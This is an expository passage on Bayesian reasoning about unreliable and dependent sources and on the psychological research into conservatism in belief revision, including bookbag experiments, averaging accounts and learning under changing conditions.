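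Whether confidence falls depends on what the suspected fault would do. If the assistant might be calling colours at random, the ratio keeps growing, because a random caller is less likely to report ten reds than a reliable one with the mostly red bag. Unanimity is suspicious only when the fault would make it more likely than honest reporting would. Gunn and colleagues describe two variations. If 80 percent of the contaminated pots are British, a long run of positives moves confidence towards 80 percent, because contamination is then itself evidence of origin. If the test still works a little on contaminated pots, confidence drops, then climbs back towards certainty as the weaker evidence accumulates.

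### When a surprising claim lowers trust in its source

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model an instrument of unknown reliability. It is either fully reliable or a randomizer, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability whatever the truth. They show that a second positive report from the same instrument, about a different prediction of the same hypothesis, can lower belief in the hypothesis. For example, suppose a hypothesis starts at 50 percent and makes two predictions, each with probability 0.3 of holding if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. If the instrument is 50 percent likely to be reliable, and a randomizer would give positive reports 90 percent of the time, one positive report raises the hypothesis to 54.5 percent and a second lowers it to 52.3 percent. Belief falls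 because each prediction is unlikely to hold even if the hypothesis is true, so a second positive report makes it more likely that the instrument is a randomizer.

Their 2003 book, *Bayesian Epistemology*, applies the model to witnesses who assert the claim itself. Let h be the listener's prior probability for the claim and r the prior probability that the witness is reliable. After the witness asserts the claim, Bayes' theorem gives

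new trust = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Trust in a witness falls when h is below a, because a reliable witness was then less likely than a randomizer to make the assertion. *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) cites the book's example, in which h is 0.3, a is 0.9 and trust drops from 0.5 to 0.25, while belief in the claim rises from 0.30 to 0.475. If more independent witnesses assert the same thing, the claim becomes more plausible and trust in the first witness recovers, reaching 0.42 with three witnesses and passing 0.5 with six. Madsen and colleagues asked 100 people about a predicted stock-market crash and found the same fall and recovery in trust.

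Surprise does not, however, reduce the weight of the first report. In this model, the likelihood ratio of an assertion is

1 + r / ((1 − r)a)

which does not contain h. In the example it is 2.1, and it would be 2.1 for a claim the listener thought almost certain or almost impossible. The prior odds already include the listener's surprise. A listener who shrinks the likelihood ratio as well, because the claim is hard to believe, counts the surprise twice.

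Later reports from the same source are harder to handle because, after the first report, trust and the claim are connected: if the source is reliable, the claim must be true. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 1 percent chance, thinks the source is 50 percent likely to be reliable, and assumes that an unreliable source would toss a coin (a = 0.5). The source then makes the same assertion ten times. If the listener considers all ten reports together, belief in the claim rises to 91 percent, because ten matching coin tosses are so unlikely. But the listener might instead update after each report and carry forward only the new levels of belief and trust, forgetting that the two are connected. Trust then falls to 2 percent after the first report and about 0.1 percent after the second, and belief stays at 3 percent however many more reports arrive.

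That listener distrusts the source because it contradicts their opinion, then dismisses the contradiction because they distrust the source. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, regard the joint calculation as correct but think that real reasoners can hardly avoid the step-by-step version, because they cannot know in advance what a source will report next. In their simulations, listeners who revised trust step by step virtually ignored the reports if they began with a strong and accurate idea of how often such claims are true.

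The problem is worse in a rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which allows a source to be anything from perfectly reliable to a consistent liar. The 1 percent listener might start with a suitably vague prior centred on a reliability of two-thirds, the expected value in the simulations of Merdes and colleagues. After two surprising assertions, expected reliability falls to 0.41. The listener now thinks the source is probably a liar, so a third assertion lowers the listener's belief in the claim. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* (Henderson and Gebharter, 2021) shows that people who start with different opinions of their sources can move further apart on the same evidence.

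The joint calculation also has a weakness, because it moves the listener to 91 percent only by assuming that an unreliable source would contradict itself. A source with a fixed misconception, or a lie to maintain, would repeat itself as steadily as a reliable one. Bovens and Hartmann's model treats unreliable sources as randomizers, and Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, names this as one of two limitations of the model. A listener who suspects a fixed error has good reason to give the tenth repetition almost no weight.

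A track record is a better guide to reliability than the listener's own opinion. If the listener can compare the source's past reports with what turned out to be true, trust no longer depends on the belief the source disputes. Merdes and colleagues found that revising trust helped little without such a record. Over sequences of ten reports, listeners who started at even odds and revised their trust were about as accurate as those who never changed it.

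### Copied reports

Now suppose several assistants call out colours in turn. The first draws a chip and names its colour correctly. Each later assistant repeats the previous call with probability 0.5, and otherwise draws a fresh chip and names its colour correctly. The listener cannot tell which calls are copies.

After a call of "red", the probability of another "red" is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 if the bag is mostly red and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it is mostly blue. The repeated call shifts the log-odds by ln(0.85/0.65), about 0.27, which is less than a third of the shift from an independent call, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A change to "blue" shifts the log-odds by the same amount as an independent call, but towards mostly blue, because a copied call would have been "red".

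The order of the calls therefore matters, although the bag never changes. Eight reds followed by four blues add up to 1.07 in log-odds, a probability of 0.75. If each blue instead falls between two reds, the same twelve calls add up to 1.65, a probability of 0.84. An evaluator who treated the calls as independent draws would expect 0.97 in both cases.

The possible allowances shrink different updates. The table shows the correct shift in log-odds towards the mostly red bag under each of them:

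| What the listener allows for | First "red" | Tenth "red" in a row | "Blue" after ten reds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.85 | +0.85 | −0.85 |
| A 0.1 chance of a swap before each draw | +0.85 | about 0 | −1.69 |
| Independent errors, 80 percent reliability | +0.49 | +0.49 | −0.49 |
| A 5 percent chance that the source always says "red" | +0.76 | −0.14 | +7.20 |
| Each call copying the last half the time | +0.85 | +0.27 | −0.85 |

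A small move towards blue on the last call is justified only if the sources' errors are independent. Copying is a good reason to give little weight to agreement between sources, but not to dismiss a report that disagrees.

Sources that don't copy each other may still share a background that affects their reliability. Madsen and colleagues consider experts who all trained at the same school, where poor teaching would affect them all. Suppose three experts assert a claim, each is 50 percent likely to be reliable, and an unreliable one would assert it with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true. If their reliabilities are independent, the three assertions have a combined likelihood ratio of 9.4. If the school makes either all three reliable or all three unreliable, the ratio is 2.4, barely more than the 2.1 from one expert.

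### Effective sample size

When the reports are numerical estimates, such as several forecasts of tomorrow's temperature, a simple formula gives the number of independent reports that they are worth. Suppose n estimates are equally accurate, with errors of variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is

s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of m independent estimates would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

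m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.5, ten estimates are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. The total can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case. Even at r = 0.1, a hundred estimates are worth about nine independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, concentrating on normally distributed errors because they are tractable and often a reasonable approximation.

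The formula applies only when every pair of reports has the same correlation, and r must be the correlation between their errors. Two good thermometers agree all year because both follow the temperature, so their agreement doesn't show whether their errors are correlated. The formula also fits the copied calls badly, because the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring calls and halves with each further step along the chain. Putting r = 0.5 into the formula would value ten calls at 1.8 independent ones, but ten reds in a row are worth 3.26 in log-odds, or nearly four chips.

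Whether the sources are equally accurate also matters. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* found that under normality the combined opinion is quite sensitive to the dependence between sources. Suppose two forecasters' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2 degrees and a correlation of 0.9. If the more accurate forecaster predicts 10 degrees and the other predicts 13, the best combined estimate is about 8.3, which is outside the range of both forecasts. The less accurate forecaster makes a larger version of mostly the same error, so the gap between the forecasts shows the direction in which both are wrong. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.54, compared with 0.80 if the errors were independent. Dependence therefore makes the evidence more valuable in this case, if the listener knows the correlation.

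### Does ignoring these problems make beliefs too extreme?

In *The importance of being conservative* (1978), the psychologist David Navon offers two proofs about reasoners who apply Bayes' theorem without checking its premises. If they treat data as independent given the hypothesis when the data are not, their posterior odds are likely to be too extreme. If they treat data of uncertain reliability as fully reliable, they will overestimate the odds. Navon argued that both problems are very common and that people often cannot tell how serious they are in a given case, so a general tendency to revise too little could be a useful correction.

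When errors are independent, the formula for a single report shows that a report moves the log-odds less than the chip itself would, for any q between 0.5 and 1. A listener who treats the report as a sighting of the chip therefore updates too far. This requires the chance of error to be the same under both hypotheses. The general formula that Corner and colleagues use allows that chance to differ, and then a report can move the log-odds more than the chip would. For example, an assistant might name every chip correctly with the mostly red bag but always say "blue" with the mostly blue one. A single "red" from this unreliable source would prove that the bag is mostly red, while seeing a red chip directly would only multiply the odds by 7/3.

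Navon claims only that dependence is likely to make the odds too extreme, and this claim has more exceptions. It holds for copying, which makes agreement more likely whichever bag is in use and so brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. But Goldstein showed in 1979 that dependence between yes-or-no observations can make the odds either too high or too low, depending on its type. For example, suppose an experimenter draws chips, without putting them back, from one of two bags of ten. One bag has seven red chips and three blue, and the other has the reverse. Three reds in a row have a likelihood ratio of 35, compared with 12.7 if the experimenter returned each chip. A fourth red would prove that the chips came from the mostly red bag, because the other has only three reds.

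Reports that tend to agree can be stronger evidence than independent ones. Bovens and Hartmann compared two positive readings of the same quantity from one instrument with one positive reading from each of two instruments. In one of their examples, each instrument has a 20 percent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive reading only 20 percent of the time. A hypothesis that starts at 50 percent rises to 80 percent if both readings come from the same instrument and to 77 percent if they come from different ones. An unreliable instrument would seldom give two positives, so the second reading is also good evidence that the instrument works. Two positives from a single instrument support the hypothesis more whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than one half, where r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive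 reading.

In *Statistical and metastatistical considerations in analysing the desirability of human Bayesian conservatism* (1981), a reply to Goldstein, Navon accepts that pure statistics cannot settle which kind of dependence prevails in the real world, but argues on logical grounds that the kind calling for smaller revisions is the most typical. This is a claim about how often people meet copied or overlapping evidence, so a survey of actual cases would support it better than logical argument does. Even if Navon is right about the typical case, a reasoner who shrinks every update by the same amount will move too little when the evidence is independent and too far when the copying is heavier than usual.

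## Did people's conservatism come from doubts about the laboratory's assumptions?

The suggestion that conservative subjects were reasoning as they would outside the laboratory came soon after the finding itself. Lawrence Phillips, William Hays and Ward Edwards ran the first conservatism experiment between 1960 and 1962. Subjects saw a display of 48 probabilities, which gave the chance of each of twelve possible observations under each of four hypotheses. All of them drew far less certainty from the data than Bayes' theorem would justify. In his 1965 report, Edwards offered two speculations about the cause.

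Edwards speculated that people might demand a lot of evidence before they act because the world is always changing and evidence can go out of date. They could easily learn to do this from being punished for acting on outdated evidence. His other speculation was that people may discount items of evidence that look alike because they are used to seeing the same thing repeatedly. Someone who sees John in the office, looks again and sees John again does not conclude that two people are there. If people do discount similar items, Edwards reasoned, items of different kinds should move opinion more than items of the same kind.

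### Habits from outside the laboratory

Winkler and Murphy developed these remarks into an argument in 1973. They did not claim it was original, and credited Phillips, Hays and Edwards with raising both change and dependence earlier. They argued that the bookbag task is simple but unfamiliar, so a subject with no feel for random draws from a bag may treat it, at least in part, like the inferences of ordinary life. The subject may then make allowances for change, error and overlap that are unnecessary in the task.

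Winkler and Murphy called this "one possible explanation", and put a question mark after the word "artifact" in their heading. They said it was also possible that everyday evidence is usually weaker than the evidence experimenters use. A subject who expected each item to be of about ordinary strength would under-update on strong evidence and over-update on weak evidence. The psychologist David Schum had described that pattern, and Edwards's report gives an example. When the data barely helped distinguish the hypotheses, subjects' estimates usually became more extreme than the correct ones. This result is harder to explain by an allowance for change, error or overlap, because in the simple forms set out earlier, none of them makes a first update from even odds larger than the benchmark.

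Experiments with more realistic material gave the argument some support. When Du Charme and Cameron Peterson replaced the chips with the heights of men and women, conservatism fell by about half. Other changes that made the experiments more realistic often reduced or removed it. But changing the material alters several things at once. Heights are more familiar than bags of chips, and they also come from a different kind of distribution. Winkler and Murphy conceded that most of the modified experiments were still artificial. They also saw that in realistic settings people can disagree about the right statistical model, which leaves no single benchmark for judging whether someone is conservative.

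Training studies are just as hard to interpret. In *Subjective Sampling Distributions and Conservatism* (1968), Wheeler and Beach had subjects estimate how often various samples would come from two populations, then showed them samples to teach them what the data implied. The training reduced conservatism, but it may have done so by replacing a habit from daily life or by correcting a mistaken idea of how samples behave.

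### A test with a changing process

James Chinnis and Cameron Peterson directly tested the idea that conservatism carries over from changing environments, in work published in 1968 and in *Nonstationary processes and conservative inference* (1970). Winkler and Murphy acknowledged that the results appeared to refute this idea, but replied that the setting was artificial and that the kind of change it involved was very simple and perhaps unlike change in the real world.

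The objection that the task is artificial seems weak, because the hypothesis is that people carry an allowance for change into artificial tasks, so a task with bags and chips is a reasonable place to look for it. The objection that the task is too simple is stronger. People whose habits suit slow drift might apply them elsewhere but not to a process with a few simple rules. But this objection makes the hypothesis hard to refute unless its proponents specify which kinds of change should trigger the habit.

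Du Charme's 1969 experiments provide another check, although he designed them for a different purpose. He told 26 students that he had picked either the male or the female population at random, then showed them heights one at a time. After each height, the students gave their odds on a scale that went up to a million to one. In one sequence, the correct odds rose to 100 to 1 for one population and then returned to even by the sixth height.

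A student who thought the population might have changed should have ended up favouring the population that the later heights supported. Suppose the first three heights favoured one population, the last three favoured the other equally strongly, and the student allowed a 0.1 chance of a swap before each new height. The two-state rule then gives final odds of 12 to 1 for the population favoured by the last three heights. Even a 0.01 chance of a swap gives 2.5 to 1. The students' average answer was 1.9 to 1 for the population favoured *first*, with a 95 percent confidence interval that included even odds.

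This is only one sequence, and the earlier heights stayed on display throughout, which may have discouraged people from considering change. Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, reports a strong effect in the other direction, with people giving too much weight to the later of two samples. So people could have been allowing for change in some tasks, but it does not look like a habit they brought to all of them.

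### Doubting the experimenter

In 2010, Corner and colleagues argued that subjects may not fully believe they are seeing random draws, and that this would be reasonable because in many of the classic studies the draws weren't random. The experimenter could tell the chips apart by touch and would produce whichever colour the script required. Du Charme did something similar in his experiment with heights, composing the twelve key sequences by hand and mixing in others so that students wouldn't notice how little the key ones resembled random samples.

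In Corner and colleagues' simulation, the subject treats each chip as a report about the chip that an honest random draw would have produced, and thinks such reports are right 60 percent of the time. The simulated subject reproduces two results from Phillips and Edwards, that conservatism stays about constant as data accumulate and that it is greater when each chip is more diagnostic. The constancy follows from assuming that the experimenter's deviations are independent from one draw to the next. Corner and colleagues admit that this assumption is arguably wrong for draws that all come from one person with a script, but reply that a subject who cannot know the script has little else on which to base a model.

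The effect of diagnostic value is in the right direction but very small. The simulated accuracy ratio is 0.189 for 70/30 bags and 0.197 for 60/40 bags, a difference of about 4 percent. Under this model, no assumed reliability makes the two ratios differ by more than 5 percent. The student in Edwards's report who moved about equally far for both kinds of bag had a ratio roughly twice as high for the 60/40 bags. That was one student, who saw the two kinds of sequence mixed together, but an experiment would need a great many subjects to detect a difference of 4 percent.

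The explanation also requires a lot of doubt. To produce the average ratio of 0.22 that Edwards found with the washers, a subject would have to believe that the experimenter showed the wrong colour on 38 percent of draws. For the 0.345 found with the logarithmic pointer, the figure is 32 percent. Corner and colleagues describe the doubt as a mundane default, not active distrust, which would more plausibly lead subjects to assume that 90 or 95 percent of draws were shown correctly. With 70/30 bags, those assumptions give accuracy ratios of 0.78 and 0.89. Ordinary caution about experimenters could therefore explain only a small part of the conservatism that the Michigan studies measured.

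This evidence comes from a simulation, which can show that doubt would produce the pattern but not that anyone had the doubt. Corner and colleagues acknowledged this and asked for experiments that manipulate reliability. They suggested letting subjects draw the chips themselves, because Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank had found in 1988 that a similar change reduced people's apparent neglect of base rates. If conservatism disappeared when subjects made their own draws, that would be strong evidence for the account.

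There is some indirect evidence that trust matters. Corner and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which people who had just been deceived in one experiment scrutinised the messages in the next more carefully, and a 1977 study in which an earlier manipulation, not necessarily a deceptive one, made people respond less to verbal conditioning. They also draw on McKenzie, Wixted and Noelle (2004), who studied people's confidence when judging one item at a time and when choosing between two. Earlier researchers had found it inconsistent across the two formats. McKenzie and colleagues added a parameter for how far subjects believed what the experimenter had told them about the task, and the answers then fitted a rational model. They suggested that fully believing an experimenter might be the only irrational thing to do. But they inferred the scepticism from the same answers it was meant to explain.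 A separate measure of what the subjects believed would make the case much stronger.

In an unpublished study that Edwards describes, Harold Dale put subjects in a simulated war game and let them estimate for themselves how likely each piece of intelligence was under each hypothesis. They were still conservative. Disbelief in the experimenter's stated probabilities cannot explain that result, although subjects may have doubted the intelligence in some other way.

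### Misreading evidence and combining it badly

The psychologists who thought conservatism was a real error disagreed about where it occurred. On one view, people think each datum, such as a red chip, is weaker evidence than it is, but combine their mistaken likelihood ratios correctly. Several studies supported this view by finding that people expect samples to vary more than they do, and revise their beliefs as Bayes' theorem would require if those expectations were right. Edwards objected that most of these studies had asked about whole samples. Judging how likely a sample is means combining several chips, so the studies may only have shown that people fail to combine evidence both when they judge samples and when they revise their beliefs.

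On the rival view, called misaggregation, people judge single items of evidence well but go wrong when they combine them. The best evidence for this came from a practical system described in Edwards (1966), *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, in which people estimate the likelihood ratio of each item and a computer multiplies the estimates. In a large military simulation, the system was at least twice as efficient as the next best of its three competitors. In a smaller laboratory task with known correct answers, it did far better than people who estimated the final odds themselves. Its results were roughly comparable with the optimal ones, sometimes more extreme and sometimes less. People who can supply usable likelihood ratios one at a time are presumably not misreading the evidence very badly.

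Misaggregation is also consistent with three experiments that Du Charme reviewed, in which subjects revised almost correctly after the first item and became conservative afterwards. Subjects who start from even odds have nothing to combine the first item with, so they could misaggregate only from the second item on.

But an evaluator cannot conclude from this that people combined the items wrongly. Somebody who believed that the items overlapped would also give each one full value on its own and give all of them together less than the sum. In the earlier copying example, the listener moves by the full 0.85 on the first "red" and by 0.27 on each one after it. Using a computer to multiply that listener's separate likelihood ratios would give a more extreme answer, which would be worse if the reports really were copies.

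Lichtenstein, Earle and Slovic come closer to separating the two in *Cue Utilization in a Numerical Prediction Task* (1974). Forty students learned to predict a number from each of two cues. All three numbers had a mean of 50, and the cues had correlations of 0.8 and 0.4 with the number to be predicted. The students had 80 practice trials with feedback on each cue, and kept a graph showing the best prediction from each. The experimenters then presented both cues together and stressed that they were independent. All 40 students gave the stronger cue too little weight. On average, they gave it about half its proper weight and gave the weaker cue about 60 percent.

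The students had learned how good each cue was from feedback, so doubt about the sources is an unlikely reason. Nor can overlap explain the answers, as one trial shows. Ten students saw the stronger cue at 64 and predicted 61.2 on average, which is exactly right. They then saw the weaker cue at 54. Since it was also above the mean, the prediction should have risen to 63, but all ten students lowered theirs, to an average of 55.4. If the students had believed that the cues had a correlation of r with each other, the best linear prediction would have been

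50 + 10 × (1.28 − 0.88r) / (1 − r²)

which never falls below about 61, whatever the value of r. Averaging explains the answer much better. The weaker cue alone implies a prediction of 51.6, and halfway between 61.2 and 51.6 is 56.4.

Lopes argued that averaging of this kind causes much of the conservatism in bookbag tasks. She proposed that people take in evidence one piece at a time, moving their current answer toward the value of each new piece. An average cannot be more extreme than its most extreme component, but the correct answer is often more extreme than any single item would justify. In experiments by James Shanteau and a colleague, evidence that favoured neither hypothesis pulled people's judgments back toward the middle. Eils, Seaver and Edwards asked people to judge the average strength of a set of samples, then calculated the total from that. The calculated totals were slightly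 too extreme, but closer to correct than the totals that other subjects judged directly.

Lopes tested the idea in two experiments, with 41 and then 39 students, who acted as machinists judging from two samples of parts whether a machine needed maintenance. In the second experiment, the machine was producing either 75 percent oversized parts or 75 percent undersized ones. If the first sample has nine large parts and one small, and the second has six large and four small, both favour the same fault, so confidence should rise after the second sample. Averaging predicts that it will fall, and Lopes found cases where confidence moved in the wrong direction.

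An allowance for change makes the same prediction. A reasoner who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the fault had switched between samples would be 99.98 percent sure after the first and 98.8 percent sure after the second. The same allowance would also account for Shanteau's result, because allowing for a possible change moves belief toward the middle even if the new evidence is worthless. The students' ratings of the first sample are more informative, because nothing has had time to change by then. Those ratings were close to the proportion of large parts, so a sample with nine large parts out of ten was rated around 0.9, while the benchmark is above 0.999. Lopes's students were also told that both samples came from the same machine, and they confirmed afterwards that they had understood.

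### Avoiding large numbers

Du Charme thought the error might lie in the answers. People may process evidence correctly but be reluctant to state extreme odds, in which case the amount of conservatism should depend on how extreme the correct answer is and not on how many items led up to it. His appendix lists the median answer for each trial, including some on which the students had seen only one height:

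| Correct odds after one height | Median answer | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 18 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 120 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 0.48 |
| 950 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 0.37 |
| 7,700 to 1 | 40 to 1 | 0.41 |

Misaggregation cannot explain the low ratios further down the table, because with one height there is nothing to combine. Change and overlap cannot explain them either. Doubt about the source could, because it limits how much any single report should shift the odds. But such doubt weakens one strong item much more than several moderate ones, and the students' answers did not reflect that difference. Their median answer was 10 to 1 when two heights together justified odds of about 860 to 1, almost the same as when a single height justified 950 to 1.

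When Du Charme set the starting odds at 10 to 1, the students revised almost correctly up to about 100 to 1. When the starting odds were 100 to 1, they went on to nearly 1,000 to 1. They seem to have been reluctant to move more than about tenfold from the starting odds, whatever those were.

A second experiment bears on Winkler and Murphy's point about familiarity. Du Charme gave 29 students the lengths of fish from invented species. The relation between their answers and the correct odds was much the same as for human heights, and did not change when he made the species easier or harder to tell apart. If people reason better about familiar material because it resembles their ordinary experience, the invented fish should have made them more conservative than the heights did.

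A reluctance to state large odds cannot be the whole explanation. The students who revised their estimates as if a 70/30 bag were 55/45 moved too little on every chip, even when the correct odds were still well below 10 to 1. Edwards considered the same idea in 1965. After comparing probabilities, spoken odds and the logarithmic pointer, he concluded that it was relevant but not the main cause. His results are hard to reconcile with Du Charme's, because accuracy ratios stayed low and constant in Edwards's bookbag studies, while answers in Du Charme's experiments were nearly right at first and then flattened. Du Charme reviewed the literature and concluded, in a passage Winkler and Murphy quote, that conservatism "is not a stable phenomenon".

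### Random error

Random error can make unbiased people look conservative. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu made this case in 1994 in *Simultaneous over- and underconfidence*. Suppose a subject who has seen eight reds and four blues is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the log-odds by 2, and so is right on average. The correct probability is 0.967, but the subject answers 0.995 half the time and 0.80 the other half, for an average of 0.90. An experimenter who computed the accuracy ratio from that average would get 0.64. Errors that cancel in log-odds still lower the average probability here, because a probability near 1 has much more room to fall than to rise.

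Averaging the log-odds, or taking the median answer, removes this effect. Du Charme plotted medians and still found conservatism. Edwards's bookbag students were mostly consistent as well as conservative. Random error probably exaggerated conservatism in studies that averaged probabilities, but such symmetrical errors cannot have produced it in Du Charme's study or Edwards's. According to Corner and colleagues, Erev and his co-authors themselves regarded conservatism as fairly robust and thought that nobody had definitively established where in the process it arises.

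### Findings that fit more than one explanation

Much of the evidence fits both a sensible allowance and an error. The table shows what each explanation predicts in its simplest form, with doubt about the source meaning independent mistakes in each report:

| Finding | Change | Doubt about the source | Overlap | Averaging | Avoiding extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a run of agreeing evidence, later updates are smaller | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
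| One very strong item moves belief too little | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Neutral evidence moves belief toward the middle | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Contrary evidence moves belief less than supporting evidence | no | no | no | no | no |

The last row describes what psychologists called the inertia effect. Du Charme cites three experiments in which people responded more readily to evidence for the hypothesis they already favoured than to evidence against it. This seriously undermines the idea that subjects were allowing for change or overlap, since both allowances make contrary evidence count for more than supporting evidence. Du Charme and Peterson found the opposite effect in 1968. Allowing for change or overlap would produce that effect, but so would a reluctance to state large odds, because a person who has stopped raising their answer near 10 to 1 can still lower it freely.

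The explanations are also compatible. Lopes expected misreading, poor combining and reluctance to give extreme answers to occur in the same tasks, although she thought poor combining mattered most. Some subjects may well have also doubted the experimenter a little, or habitually discounted repeated evidence. The clearest evidence against such allowances as the main cause is that predictions fell when they should have risen, and that people gave low odds after a single height that was strong evidence. The relevant allowance gave people no reason to move the wrong way in the first case, or less than the benchmark in the second.

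## How well do people adjust when the world changes or reports are shared?

The experiments behind the conservatism dispute mostly used independent draws from bags and populations that stayed the same. They could not show whether people would have updated differently if the world had been changing or the evidence had shared a source. Later experiments varied these conditions. If people make small updates because they sensibly allow for change and shared sources, they should discard old evidence faster when the world changes more often, and give less weight to reports that share an origin.

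### Learning faster when conditions change

In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007), 18 people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. For 120 trials, blue was correct 75 percent of the time. For another 170, one colour was correct 80 percent of the time, and the favoured colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the changing block first. The researchers used the choices to estimate each person's learning rate, the fraction of the gap between the expected and actual outcome that the person closes after a trial. This is the same as the gain in the Kalman filter.

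Learning rates were higher in the changing block, as they should be (t(17) = 2.91, p < 0.005). The researchers also simulated a Bayesian learner that had to infer how often the odds changed. Its learning rates were within one standard error of the human averages, and it predicted people's choices better than models with learning rates fitted to each person. But each average came from only nine people, so the experiment is stronger evidence that people adjust in the right direction than that they adjust by the right amount. When another 18 people did a shorter version in a brain scanner, the difference in learning rates was only a trend.

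*Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* later reported a much larger difference. In that study, 47 people had a mean learning rate of 0.68 in a changing condition, where the best rate was 0.75, and 0.03 in a stable one. At a rate of 0.68, the last two outcomes carry 90 percent of the weight in a person's estimate, while at 0.03 an outcome's influence takes about 23 trials to halve.

*Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* provides evidence that people adjust their learning to what is changing, rather than simply becoming more alert or more erratic when conditions change. Its participants learned about wins and losses that varied separately. They learned faster about whichever was changeable while the other was steady, whereas a general rise in alertness would have affected learning about both.

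Block averages can hide what people do immediately after a change. In *An approximately Bayesian delta-rule model* (2010), Nassar, Wilson and colleagues asked people to predict the next number in a series scattered around an average that occasionally jumped without warning. Participants gave a new prediction after every number, so the researchers could calculate a learning rate for each trial. People adjusted their predictions more when a number was far from what they expected, and less when they had already seen many similar ones.

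A simplified Bayesian model behaves in the same way. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* writes its learning rate as

learning rate = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

where Ω is the probability that the average has just jumped, given the latest number, and τ measures how unsure the learner still is about the current average. Suppose the numbers can run from 0 to 300, a jump has a 10 percent chance before each one, the learner expects the next number to fall within about 20 of the prediction, and τ is 0.2. The model then gives:

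| Error in the last prediction | Probability of a jump | Learning rate | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 12 |
| 60 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 42 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 79 |

An evaluator who tested this learner only with errors of 20 would see it close less than a quarter of each gap and might call it sluggish. The rule makes sense only where large errors usually come from jumps. If they came from occasional freak readings instead, the learner should give the largest errors the least weight.

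### Comparing people with the true rate of change

Glaze and colleagues, who put the two-state rule into log-odds, also tested how closely people follow it. In their main experiment, 48 people watched stars appear on a screen and judged which of two triangles had produced each one. The source switched between triangles at a hazard rate that stayed constant for each block of 1,000 trials and took one of seven values between 0.05 and 0.95. The experimenters never told participants this rate. For each block, they calculated the hazard rate that made the two-state rule best reproduce the person's choices.

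The fitted rate rose with the true rate for 47 of the 48 people, but for 46 of those it rose too little. The median slope was 0.40, so when the true rate rose by 0.1, people typically behaved as if it had risen by 0.04. The fitted rates tended to be closer than the true rates to 0.5, the rate at which only the latest observation counts. If someone's fitted rate followed a line with a slope of 0.4 that matched the true rate at 0.5, they would treat a true rate of 0.05 as 0.32. With 70/30 bags, their belief would level off at 0.78 during a long run of reds, instead of the correct 0.96.

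Lack of time to learn does not seem to be the reason, because the slope was no higher in the last 200 trials of each block. Feedback probably helped more, since the slope was 0.56 in blocks that began by showing people the correct answer after every trial.

A second experiment produced the same pattern. Thirteen people watched moving dots that reversed direction an average of once every ten seconds or twice a second. The true rates differed by a factor of 20, but the median fitted rates were 0.37 and 1.13 per second, a factor of about three.

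People still used their inaccurate estimates of the switch rate sensibly. When the stars gave only weak evidence, participants were right 74 percent of the time just after a switch in the most changeable blocks, compared with 50 percent in the most stable blocks. When no switch had occurred, they were right 57 percent of the time in the changeable blocks and 81 percent in the stable ones. The two-state rule predicts this trade-off.

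The allowance-for-change explanation of conservatism requires people to overestimate change in stable conditions. Glaze and colleagues suggest that people may expect some instability even in tasks that have none. However, they had told their participants that the triangles would "take turns", while bookbag subjects had no reason to think that the bag would change. Du Charme's students, who saw evidence that first favoured one population and then the other, showed no sign of expecting a change.

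### System neglect

In Glaze's experiments, people had to learn how often the source switched. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, displayed the rate on the screen instead. A computer drew ten balls, starting from a mostly red urn. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance that the computer would switch permanently to a mostly blue urn. After each ball, participants gave the probability that the switch had happened. The chance of a switch was 2, 5, 10 or 20 percent, and the urns were 60/40, 75/25 or 90/10, which made twelve settings.

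Suppose the first two balls are blue. With 60/40 urns and a 5 percent chance of a switch, the probability that the computer has switched is 17 percent. With 90/10 urns and a 10 percent chance, it is 92 percent. Someone who answered 60 percent in both cases would overreact in the first and underreact in the second. Massey and Wu use the term system neglect for people's tendency to respond mainly to the signals, here the colours, and too little to the system that produces them. The hypothesis predicts the most underreaction where change is common and signals are precise, and the most overreaction where change is rare and signals are noisy. It does not predict the overall level of reaction, so people could underreact in every condition and still fit the hypothesis.

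Massey and Wu based the idea on work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who distinguished the strength of evidence from its weight. If a coin lands on one side 70 percent of the time, but you don't know which side, 32 heads in 60 flips is better evidence for heads than 4 in 5, because heads lead by four flips instead of three. But people find 4 in 5 more convincing because the proportion of heads is higher. This helps explain why studies with large samples tend to find conservatism and studies with small ones often find the opposite.

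Forty people took part in the first experiment. They underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 settings. Massey and Wu then fitted a Bayesian model with added parameters for how strongly people responded to the chance of a switch and to the colours. Multiplying their estimates by the true values gives the settings that people behaved as if they were in:

| | True value | Value implied by people's answers |
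|---|---|---|
| Chance of a switch | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| | 0.20 | 0.10 |
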